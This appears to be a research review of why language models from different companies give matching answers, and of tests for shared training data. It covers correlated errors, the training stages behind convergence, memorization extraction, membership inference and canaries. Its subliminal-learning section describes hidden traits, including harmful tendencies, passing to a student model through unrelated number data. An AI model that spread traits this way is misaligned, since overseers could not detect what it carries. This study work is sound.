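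In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared models with people who had received no instructions. The human data came from a website where readers highlight passages for their own purposes, and included 2,523 sets of highlights across 120 documents. Eighteen models ranked the sentences in each document by importance. For a typical document of 70 sentences, the researchers compared selections of 14 sentences. Two readers shared 4.1 sentences, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7.

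Most of that overlap occurs because people and models both favour certain positions in a document. The researchers estimated how much two selections would overlap if each sentence were replaced by another of similar position and length. The two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than this estimate, and the two models shared 2.8 more. Those two models agreed unusually closely. Across all 153 pairs of models, the median excess was 9.3% of the selection, or about 1.3 sentences, compared with 4.0% for readers. The smallest models agreed with one another no more than people did.

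The size of the gap depends on how the sentences were selected, because the models' selections contained their top-ranked sentences while the readers' were random samples of everything they had marked. When the researchers randomly sampled the models' choices too, the gap between the GPT–Claude pair and the readers halved.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, a Duke University study, put the same 25 questions to people and models. Each asked for a reasonable quantity in a legal setting, such as the number of weeks by which a building project might overrun. About half of the 500 people gave reasonable quantities and the rest gave ideal ones, while 26 models answered each question 20 times. The models answered more uniformly than people did, and sometimes gave one fixed number where people's judgments varied. High agreement between models is therefore normal even where people disagree, so human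 behaviour is the wrong baseline for judging whether two models share a special source.

### Looking for suspicious pairs

Knowing how often models agree on average, one might expect to find pairs that agree too often. Parikh searched all 5,460 possible pairs of the 105 models for shared rare answers. He used a statistical correction that limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged pairs to 5%, and ran the test at three levels:

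1. The first level compared how often two models shared rare answers with how often each would share them with a random partner. It flagged 259 pairs. But some models often avoid the most popular answer, and any two of them will share more unpopular answers than a conventional model would, even if they have nothing else in common.
2. The second level allowed for how often each model avoids the favourite. It flagged 515 pairs, led by known relatives such as Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. A further habit could still mislead it. When Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the favourite, 82% of its distinct alternatives were the second or third most popular answer, against 18% for Phi-4. Two models that both stay near the top have few words to choose from and will often coincide.
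3. The third level allowed for both habits and flagged none of the 5,460 pairs.

Some pairs of models may still have a special connection despite the last result. The panel included successive versions of the same companies' models, and the test failed to flag even those. Two models share only a few rare answers in 96 categories, so the test had little power to detect a real connection. Correcting for the number of pairs made detection even harder. If only one pair stood out, the correction would require a result that chance produces less than about once in 109,000 tries.

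Combining pairs of models gives a stronger signal. Parikh scored each pair by adding up the rare answers it shared, giving more weight to rarer ones. Pairs from the same family scored 6.01 higher on average than pairs from different families. To see how much of this difference came from a shared tendency to give conventional or unusual answers, he replaced the actual words with random ones of similar popularity. The difference fell to 2.66, so related models also share particular rare answers.

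That finding applies to families and is much less reliable for individual models. Of the 93 models with a relative in the panel, 56 had a relative as their closest match, compared with about 43 expected from shared habits alone. An investigator who assumed that the closest match was a relative would have been wrong for the other 37 models.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Shared mistakes are usually better evidence than shared correct answers, but they are common too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, using multiple-choice results from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. The average was 60% on HELM, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has more options per question, the average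 was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points after allowing for accuracy. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time, differing on about four of some 3,100 questions. By comparison, two Llama models with a known common origin agreed 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. Their agreement is far above the baseline, but it does not show whether one model came from the other, and a mistake in the leaderboard's records could also have produced it.

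Raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly, they will agree on at least 81% of them even if their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

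With four options per question, chance agreement for these two models is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 85% of questions, CAPA is about 0.20. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so it can distinguish a confident answer from a near tie. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

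CAPA assumes that, by chance, errors would fall evenly across the wrong options. Real exam questions usually contain a tempting wrong answer, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out that models also tend to pick options in certain positions in a list. Both can lead models with no special connection to agree.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, avoid the assumption by using other models as the baseline. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions, five times each. For every pair, they estimated from the remaining 36 how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If h is that rate and the two models' error rates are p and q, the expected agreement on a wrong answer, among cases where at least one model is wrong, is:

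expected = [pq / (p + q − pq)] × h

Suppose that both models are wrong 30% of the time and that wrong answers from the other models match half the time. The expected agreement is (0.09/0.51) × 0.5, or about 8.8%, so an observed rate of 15% would be high for this pair, although it sounds low. An investigator with a suspicious match could use the same approach, leaving out the two suspected models and using unrelated models to estimate how often each wrong answer comes up.

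Tieman and Markou also found that models whose replies to open-ended requests had a similar structure tended to choose the same wrong answers in these tests. The relationship was modest, but it means similar writing style and shared errors are not fully independent evidence.

Choosing models from different families reduces shared error less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both accept the same false claim is:

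pq + ρ × √[p(1 − p)] × √[q(1 − q)]

Simple classifiers extracted each model's judgment from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families. If each model were wrong 20% of the time, those correlations would mean that both were wrong 9.8% of the time within a family and 8.2% across families, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Most of the excess over 4% would therefore remain across families.

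Models also make similar errors when forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human range comes from earlier research, so differences in the questions may explain part of the gap.

### The match rate an accuser must beat

No single percentage separates normal agreement from suspicious agreement, because the baseline changes with the question. For a one-word answer, an accuser can start with its share among other models. As with copied exam answers, the likelihood ratio for a match is at most 1 divided by that share. Parikh's counts give these results:

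| Shared answer | Share of models' answers | Highest likelihood ratio for a special source |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, as a tree | 95% | 1.05 |
| Serendipity, as any word | 46% | 2.2 |
| Honesty, as a virtue | 23% | 4.3 |
| Potato, as a vegetable | 0.5% | 207 |

Two models that both say "serendipity" provide very little evidence of a special source. A match on "potato" looks like much stronger evidence, but that word's share rests on four answers, which may all have come from one model. Anyone alleging a special source would need more samples to estimate the share, and several such matches on unrelated subjects to make a case.

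An average embedding similarity of 0.8 is normal for longer replies, so an accuser should instead compare exact wording with that of other models answering the same request. On HELM, average agreement on wrong answers was 60%, so a suspicious rate would have to be well above that and above the rate for models of similar accuracy.

The comparison models should also be similar in age and run with similar settings. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study, the excess agreement was 5.6% between two models from 2024 and 17.8% between two from 2026, so a 2024 baseline would make many current pairs look suspicious. Parikh found that turning off reasoning, the steps some models work through before answering, raised the average surprisal of 25 models from 1.54 to 2.10 bits.

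How the accuser found the match also matters. A test that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs would flag about 55 of the 5,460 in the census. If the accuser searched all the pairs and reported only the closest match, its score must exceed the highest that chance would produce in such a search. An accuser who suspected a particular pair beforehand only needs a score above the baseline for that pair, and can check the suspicion with new prompts.

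Even a carefully chosen baseline can hide a training requirement. If the same rule applied to every developer in the survey, all their models would agree more often and no pair would stand out. A rule that applied to only some developers would be easier to detect, because their models could be compared with models trained without it.

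## Which stage of training makes answers match

Surveys of finished chatbots show how often they agree, but not when in training the agreement began. Developers would normally train for a required behaviour after pretraining, so if the base model already favours the shared answer, a training requirement is a less likely explanation.

### Following the answers through training

For *The One-Word Census*, the survey of 105 models' one-word answers, Parikh also tested open model lines whose developers had released checkpoints. Each checkpoint answered the same 96 prompts 20 times, and Parikh scored its answers by their surprisal against the 105 models, with a lower score meaning more conventional answers. Three lines had a checkpoint from every stage of training: two from the Olmo family, and Tülu 3, which was built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

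| Model line | Base | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 bits | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

In every line, the largest change came at SFT. At that stage, the share of Olmo 3.1 32B's answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54%. It was 57% or 58% after the later stages.

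These figures overstate what SFT did to the models' preferences. Base models do not reliably answer requests, so Parikh had to sample raw completions and extract a word from each. An off-topic completion yields an odd word with high surprisal. SFT teaches the model to answer the question, which would lower the score even if its preferences among trees or tools stayed the same.

Parikh therefore also read the models' probabilities directly. For each category, he took about six of the most popular answers among the 105 models and checked which one the base model gave the highest probability. Base models ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In Olmo 3.1 32B, SFT mostly raised the probability of answers the model already ranked first. The most popular answer ranked first in 68% of categories both before and after SFT, but its share of the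 probability given to the candidates rose from 44% to 58%.

"Serendipity" fits this pattern less neatly. When asked to pick a word, the Olmo 3.1 32B base model never chose it in 199 answers. After SFT it was the most common choice, with 27 of 198 answers (14%), before falling to 7% after preference training and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. Some of those examples simulate a tool that returns random words, and the tool returned "serendipity" most often, 21 times. Parikh did not retrain the model without these examples, so they are only a possible cause. The base model may also have had a slight preference for the word, since a word with a probability as high as about 1.5% could still be absent from 199 answers.

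Further training of a base model can also make its answers less conventional. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 both descend from the V3 base model, but they scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits in the census. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in seven. Their most frequent answers differed in 40 categories. Much of the gap in scores came from V3.2 choosing less likely words more often. When Parikh requested the most likely word every time, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03. V3.2 had both continued training and a new form of reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show which of them made its answers more varied.

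### Preferences already present in base models

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that models acquire shared preferences during pretraining and that SFT reveals them. Fortier and colleagues gave the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to four Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models. After SFT, a model's replies to the same request usually had an average similarity above 0.7, and later stages added little. A score at that level is by itself weak evidence that the replies are the same, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies with different ideas also score about 0.7.

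Their training experiments are more informative. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 examples of metaphors. None of the metaphors was about the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The resulting model still had a favourite comparison for four of the five.

The researchers then repeated the training with one extra metaphor for each topic. When that metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, the comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of new metaphors, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most frequent comparison, the range was 1% to 12%. The model did not learn to make comparisons with food at all. After training on a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its replies.

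Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that SFT can amplify a shared answer but not introduce one is too strong. In their own follow-up, the model learned an implausible metaphor for time when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. A developer with a rule to follow could easily supply that many examples. The experiment also suggests that models need very little training to settle on a conventional answer and more to adopt a strange one, so a shared strange answer is better evidence of something specific in post-training than a shared conventional one.

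The same researchers also drew out the preferences without fine-tuning, by giving base models an unfinished metaphor preceded by "Sure! Happy to help.", which imitates the start of a chatbot's reply. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of completions, while Olmo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but each most often compared nostalgia to something different. These preferences may not come from human writing. Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to converge because its pretraining included more assistant-style text.

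Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) found a similar pattern in supposedly random choices in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*. They gave OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models 15 tasks, such as picking a digit or rolling a die, and began the reply in 100 different ways, from formal to playful. The numbers the base models picked most often depended on the opening words, with one opening leading to many 7s and another to many 1s. After SFT, the opening hardly mattered, and the results closely resembled those that one opening had produced in the base model. The researchers call those base-model results the seed.

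Later training concentrated probability on the seed's most common answers. To measure this, Samanta and colleagues took the answers that made up the top 90% of the seed's probability and added up the probability each later model gave them. By the end of training, this total was about 1.43 times the base model's average in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tülu 3. Choosing a number from 1 to 500 was an exception, perhaps because the results were spread too thinly to identify a seed.

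A seed from one family's base model could also match the results of SFT in the other, even though different organisations had pretrained the two base models. This is the most direct evidence here that separate developers can arrive at the same preference. But Samanta and colleagues chose each seed because it was the closest of the 100 candidates to the results of SFT, so the match is partly due to selection. Nobody has yet shown that the seed can be identified before SFT.

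### The case for preference training

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the loss of variety to preference training. Liu sampled ten answers from each model to every question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and grouped similar answers. In Zephyr, a model line built on Mistral 7B, all ten answers fell into one group for 0.0% of questions at the base stage, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after preference training. For Tülu 3, the final figure was only 0.5%. For Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the figure rose from 1.0% to 28.5%, but that comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show which stage caused the rise. The results also depend on the grouping method. In Liu's main test, 40% of questions produced a single group when answers were grouped by shared word pairs, and 79% did when they were grouped by embeddings.

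Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed typicality bias as a reason why preference training would narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding that raters tend to favour responses to which base models assign higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Liu reports that Zhang and colleagues' measure of diversity fell from 20.8% to 10.8% after preference training.

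Even a mild bias could have a large effect. In the standard theory of preference training, a setting called β keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, and a smaller β lets it move further. For two possible answers, the theory gives:

odds after training = odds before training × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the model starts out twice as likely to tell the familiar one, and raters prefer it 60% of the time. The raters' odds are 60/40, or 1.5. If β is 0.1, the odds after training are 2 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 115 to 1. Actual training may stop well before this limit. Still, the calculation shows how a slight preference for familiar jokes, shared by raters at unrelated companies, could turn the atoms joke from one likely pun into the usual one.

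The dispute over stages may come down to the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three lines that began with the same Olmo 3 base model. They generated 16 replies per prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning:

| Olmo 3 line | Change at SFT | Change at preference training | Change at reinforcement learning | Base model's variety retained |
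|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think learned from the outputs of only two teachers during SFT, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. Instruct's SFT also started from the model that Think's SFT had produced, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. It does show that the same sequence of methods can remove variety at different stages. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also found that SFT can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and dataset.

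The answers lost variety mainly in meaning. On a story-writing task, Think's vocabulary score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the narrowing also reflects better answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone on one set of programming problems, the loss of variety was only 38% as large.

These measurements compare each model only with itself, but for models from different companies to agree, they must also settle on the same answers. The census and the experiments on base models suggest that they often do, because pretraining gives them similar preferences. On either account of the stages, two developers' models can give the same answer without a common training requirement. But an answer that first became common at SFT could still reflect a requirement, because developers would probably teach a required answer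 at that stage.

### Models trained on one another's output

Indirect distillation, through AI-written text on the web, can also make different companies' models more alike. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) cite an estimate that AI wrote up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. They studied a cycle in which several companies first train models on a mixture of public and private data. Each company then updates its model on a mixture of its original data and the pooled text published from all the models.

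Suppose company A's private data lead its model to use a certain phrase in 40% of relevant replies, while company B's model never uses it. The pooled output then contains the phrase 20% of the time. If each company takes half of its next training data from the pool and half from its original data, and the models reproduce the rates in their data, A's rate falls to 30% and B's rises to 10%. If they train only on the pool, both rates become 20%. B's model would pick up the phrase even if A had adopted it to satisfy a contract that doesn't apply to B.

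Vu and colleagues derived the general result for linear regression, a far simpler model than a chatbot. After the first update, each company's model depends partly on the private data of all the others, even though no company has shared its data. In experiments with language models, they found that this exchange can teach a model concepts missing from its own data, but can also make the models more alike on tasks they share.

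Training on AI-written text does not always lead to conventional answers. DeepSeek trained V3-0324 partly on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. V3.2 inherited that training, yet it was the third most divergent model in the census.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also inherit a trait from text that does not mention it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, fine-tuned a student on the sequences without showing it the owl instruction, and asked for its favourite animal. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students named owls more than 60% of the time, up from a baseline of about 12%.

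The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that a tendency towards broadly harmful behaviour can also pass through number sequences, and that traits can pass through code and simple mathematical reasoning.

In their original experiments, Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed from teacher to student only when both shared the same base model. DAIR.AI's summary of the later version, *Subliminal Learning*, reports one exception, in which traits also passed between networks with different starting weights in a test using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Those networks are not chatbots, so the result gives little reason to expect the effect between language models that different companies pretrained separately.

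Researchers do not yet agree on the mechanism. Zur and colleagues proposed that some words and numbers are entangled inside a model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes a particular number more likely. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the few places in a sequence where the trait changes the teacher's choice of number. Excluding those places from training removed the effect.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning occurred under much narrower conditions in open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect depended heavily on the size of this addition, called its rank. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for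 dolphins did not pass at any rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. They could not explain the stronger results that Cloud and colleagues obtained with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The match also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's standard system prompt when they trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%. An outsider who tested the student without that prompt could easily have missed the inherited preference.

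A student can therefore carry a teacher's trait even if the two models share no telltale phrases and a search of the training data finds no mention of it. If the teacher's developer had trained that trait to satisfy a requirement, the student might acquire it with no visible sign of its origin. The experiments so far make this most plausible for companies that fine-tune the same open base model. Nature Asia notes that the traits tested were simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees. These experiments do not show whether a more complex trait, such as a rule about how to answer political questions, could also pass through unrelated data.

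## Tests for shared training text

When two companies' models use the same unusual sentence, the simplest explanation is that both trained on a passage containing it. An outsider can check this by asking each model to continue the passage, measuring how probable its wording is under each model, or searching the training data if the developer has published it. Each test examines one model at a time, so two positive results show that both models learned the text, but not whether they learned it from the same source.

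### Passages that a model can reproduce

Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce specific training text word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines it in terms of extraction. A string is extractable with *k* tokens of context if it follows some *k*-token prompt in the training data and the model reproduces it from that prompt when always picking the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

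Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They gave each model the start of a passage from the Pile and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. Success was also more likely when the passage appeared more often in the Pile or the prompt was longer. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced 33% of passages from 50-token prompts and 65% from 450-token prompts. The researchers chose many repeated passages, so these rates are much higher than for typical training text.

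They also gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on a different collection. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases. That 6% is a rough baseline for how often a model can complete passages from a collection it wasn't trained on.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured a probability instead of a yes-or-no result. They moved through each of 200 books ten characters at a time, gave a model 50 tokens, and calculated the chance that it would produce exactly the next 50. This chance is the product of the 50 token probabilities, so it is tiny unless nearly all of them are high. If each were 90%, the product would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They counted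 a passage as memorized if the product was at least 0.1%.

Most of the 14 open models had memorized little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, however, had memorized almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, though only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, the collection that contained both.

To check for false positives, the researchers tested Llama models on four books published after the models were trained. In one book, only the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability of one in a quadrillion or higher. The researchers also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. From a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it could reproduce only widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

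Shared memorization of famous quotations is also weak evidence that models trained on the same book. The seven largest models in the study, from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google, had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both parts contain quotations that appear widely online, so a model could have learned them without training on the novel. A shared passage that is rarely quoted would be much better evidence.

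Failure to reproduce a passage is weak evidence that a model never trained on it. Llama 3.1 70B and the smaller Pythia 12B both trained on Books3, but Cooper and colleagues could extract 91% of a Harry Potter book from Llama and only 0.4% from Pythia, using a threshold of 1%.

Commercial chatbots usually return only text, so outsiders cannot calculate these probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, compared long outputs from four commercial models with the original books. They counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. For the same Harry Potter book, their best runs gave these results:

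| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest near-verbatim stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking of how much they memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its result does not show whether it had memorized the rest. Most experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and none could continue even its opening.

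Chance cannot plausibly explain a match of several thousand words. The atoms joke is about ten words long, well below the minimum of about 38 used in earlier extraction studies, and it appears on many pages. Two models could both reproduce it without having trained on any of the same pages.

### Looking for fainter traces

Models cannot reproduce most of their training text, but training on a passage tends to make its wording slightly more probable. Membership inference uses this effect to test whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to score a passage.

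The simplest score is the loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the token probabilities. Suppose a model gives the five tokens of a short passage probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50%, 90% and 2%, where the last token is a rare surname. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69, 0.11 and 3.91, so the loss is about 1.01. A low loss suggests the model trained on the passage. But a cliché has a low loss under any model, and an unusual passage can have a high loss even after training.

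Min-K% averages only the least probable K% of tokens, because an unseen passage is likely to contain a few very surprising ones. If K is 20, the score for the five-token passage depends on the surname alone and is 3.91.

A third method subtracts the loss under a reference model, to allow for how predictable the passage is in general. Suppose the reference model gives the surname a probability of 0.1% and agrees on the other four tokens. Its loss is 1.61, and the calibrated score is:

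1.01 − 1.61 = −0.60

A negative score means that the suspect model predicts the passage better than the reference model does, which is weak evidence that the suspect model trained on it. The reference model should have trained on similar text but not on the passage itself. Duan and colleagues found such reference models hard to choose because developers collect overlapping parts of the web.

Researchers often summarise a test's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training document above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Duan and colleagues tested five scores on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and none reached 0.6 on any type of text except computer code. They attributed the poor results partly to training on each document only about once. Unseen documents also resembled the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia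 articles appeared somewhere in the training data.

Earlier tests had looked more successful because of how researchers chose the documents. One widely used set, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training documents and articles from after 2023 as unseen ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier that only counted the words in each article caught 94.7% of the training documents while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. It did much better than the best published test without using the language model at all. The two groups differed in date, and therefore in vocabulary. When *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) removed the difference in dates, the AUC of Min-K% fell to about 0.4 on two types of text, which is worse than guessing.

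Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison using a checkpoint saved partway through training. The developers had shuffled the training data, so passages used before and after the checkpoint differed only in whether the model had seen them yet. Six scoring methods performed no better than chance on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) also reports average AUCs of 0.50 or 0.51 on five types of pretraining text. Wang and colleagues note that Jamie Hayes and others have made stronger tests work on pretrained models, but those tests require pretraining many reference models, which is extremely expensive.

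*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* measured how training on a single document affects a model's predictions of that document. Before partly retraining OLMo 2, the researchers matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to include. Their main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model had seen neither document before. Including a document once made its tokens about 2% more probable on average, relative to its partner's. The included document gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs.

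Even so, documents varied too much to determine reliably whether any one of them had been in the training data. The researchers had an ideal reference model, trained identically except for the inserted documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the calibrated loss identified only 3.8% of the included ones. Without a reference model, the best AUC was 0.57.

Repetition made papers considerably easier to identify. When the researchers included scientific papers eight times each, they could identify 79% of them. Combining documents also helped. With the ideal reference model, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, but with an earlier published checkpoint as the reference, 87 pairs were necessary. After post-training, 89% of the average effect remained.

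In the same experiment, training on scientific papers also made similar papers outside the training data more probable. Their log-likelihood rose by about 0.042 per token, almost twice the extra gain from including a particular paper. An investigator who compared two companies' models using a poor reference could therefore wrongly conclude that both had trained on the same paper, when they had only trained on the same kind of paper.

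### Tests with a known error rate

A match would be easier to interpret if investigators knew the test's false positive rate. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) provides a test with a known false positive rate for benchmarks, the public sets of questions used to measure models' abilities. The questions in a benchmark file often have no meaningful order, so a model that never trained on the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. A model that memorized the file may do so.

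The test compares the log-likelihood of the published order with that of many random shuffles. If *m* is the number of shuffles and *b* is the number with a higher log-likelihood than the published order, the p-value is:

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose an investigator tries 99 shuffles and two of them score higher than the published order:

p = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03

If the model had never trained on the file, the published order would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have a 3% chance of finishing in the top three. The probability that the model never trained on the file can differ from 3%, because it also depends on how likely the model was to have trained on the file in the first place.

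With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01, and much lower values would require an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version that divides the file into blocks, compares each block's published order with the average of its own shuffles, and tests whether the published order tends to score higher.

A check of the method used a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks. Both versions of the method detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times in the training data and missed the three that appeared once. Further tests suggested that detection became possible at about four copies.

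They then tested five existing models on eight benchmarks. Only one benchmark gave a low p-value, 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions. The researchers reported 38 results, so a standard correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.05/38, or about 0.0013. They advised caution about a result so close to this limit.

If two models prefer the same arbitrary order, this suggests that both trained on the file or a copy of it, just as a shared mistake suggests that two manuscripts have a common source. But an investigator should not multiply the two p-values, because the published order might by chance suit language models in general, perhaps because similar questions happen to be next to each other. Both models would then favour that order without having seen the file. Researchers have also used the order of a model's training data to test whether another model was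 derived from that model.

Dataset inference extends membership inference from single documents to collections. As *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) explains, the investigator computes membership inference scores for documents from the suspect collection and from a second collection that the model was definitely not trained on. The investigator uses part of both collections to learn which combination of scores separates them best, then runs a statistical test on the remaining documents to check whether the combined scores are stronger evidence of training for the suspect collection than for the second one.

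The error rate is valid only if the two collections are alike in everything except whether the model trained on them. Otherwise the test can produce false positives, as happened with WikiMIA. Authors rarely keep back unpublished work to serve as the unseen collection. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating that collection with AI, but acknowledges that generated text may differ from the original in ways that affect the result. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) offers a version that needs only a model's written answers, though it can fail if the developer trained on less than half of the collection.

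An owner can also prepare for a test by planting a canary, which is distinctive text included only to reveal copying. A canary in a copyrighted work is also called a copyright trap. Choosing the canary at random from a set of similar texts lets the owner calculate the test's false-positive rate. Suppose an author writes 1,000 similar nonsense sentences and publishes one at random. If a model later gives the published sentence a higher probability than all 999 others, the p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001.

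More elaborate canaries can survive some editing. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes canaries that readers do not notice but that change how a model trained on them answers particular questions. Its test kept an AUC above 0.86 even after the whole text was paraphrased. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) adds a statistical pattern to an entire dataset and looks for it in the answers of models fine-tuned on that dataset. In 12 checks on models that had not trained on the marked data, the lowest p-value was 0.10, so there were no false detections.

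An author could publish a different canary on each of several websites to find out which copy each company collected. This would help establish whether two models learned a text from the same place. But the author has to plant the canaries before the companies collect their data, so this method can't explain a match that someone has already noticed unless the shared text happened to contain a canary.

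### The case of "vegetative electron microscopy"

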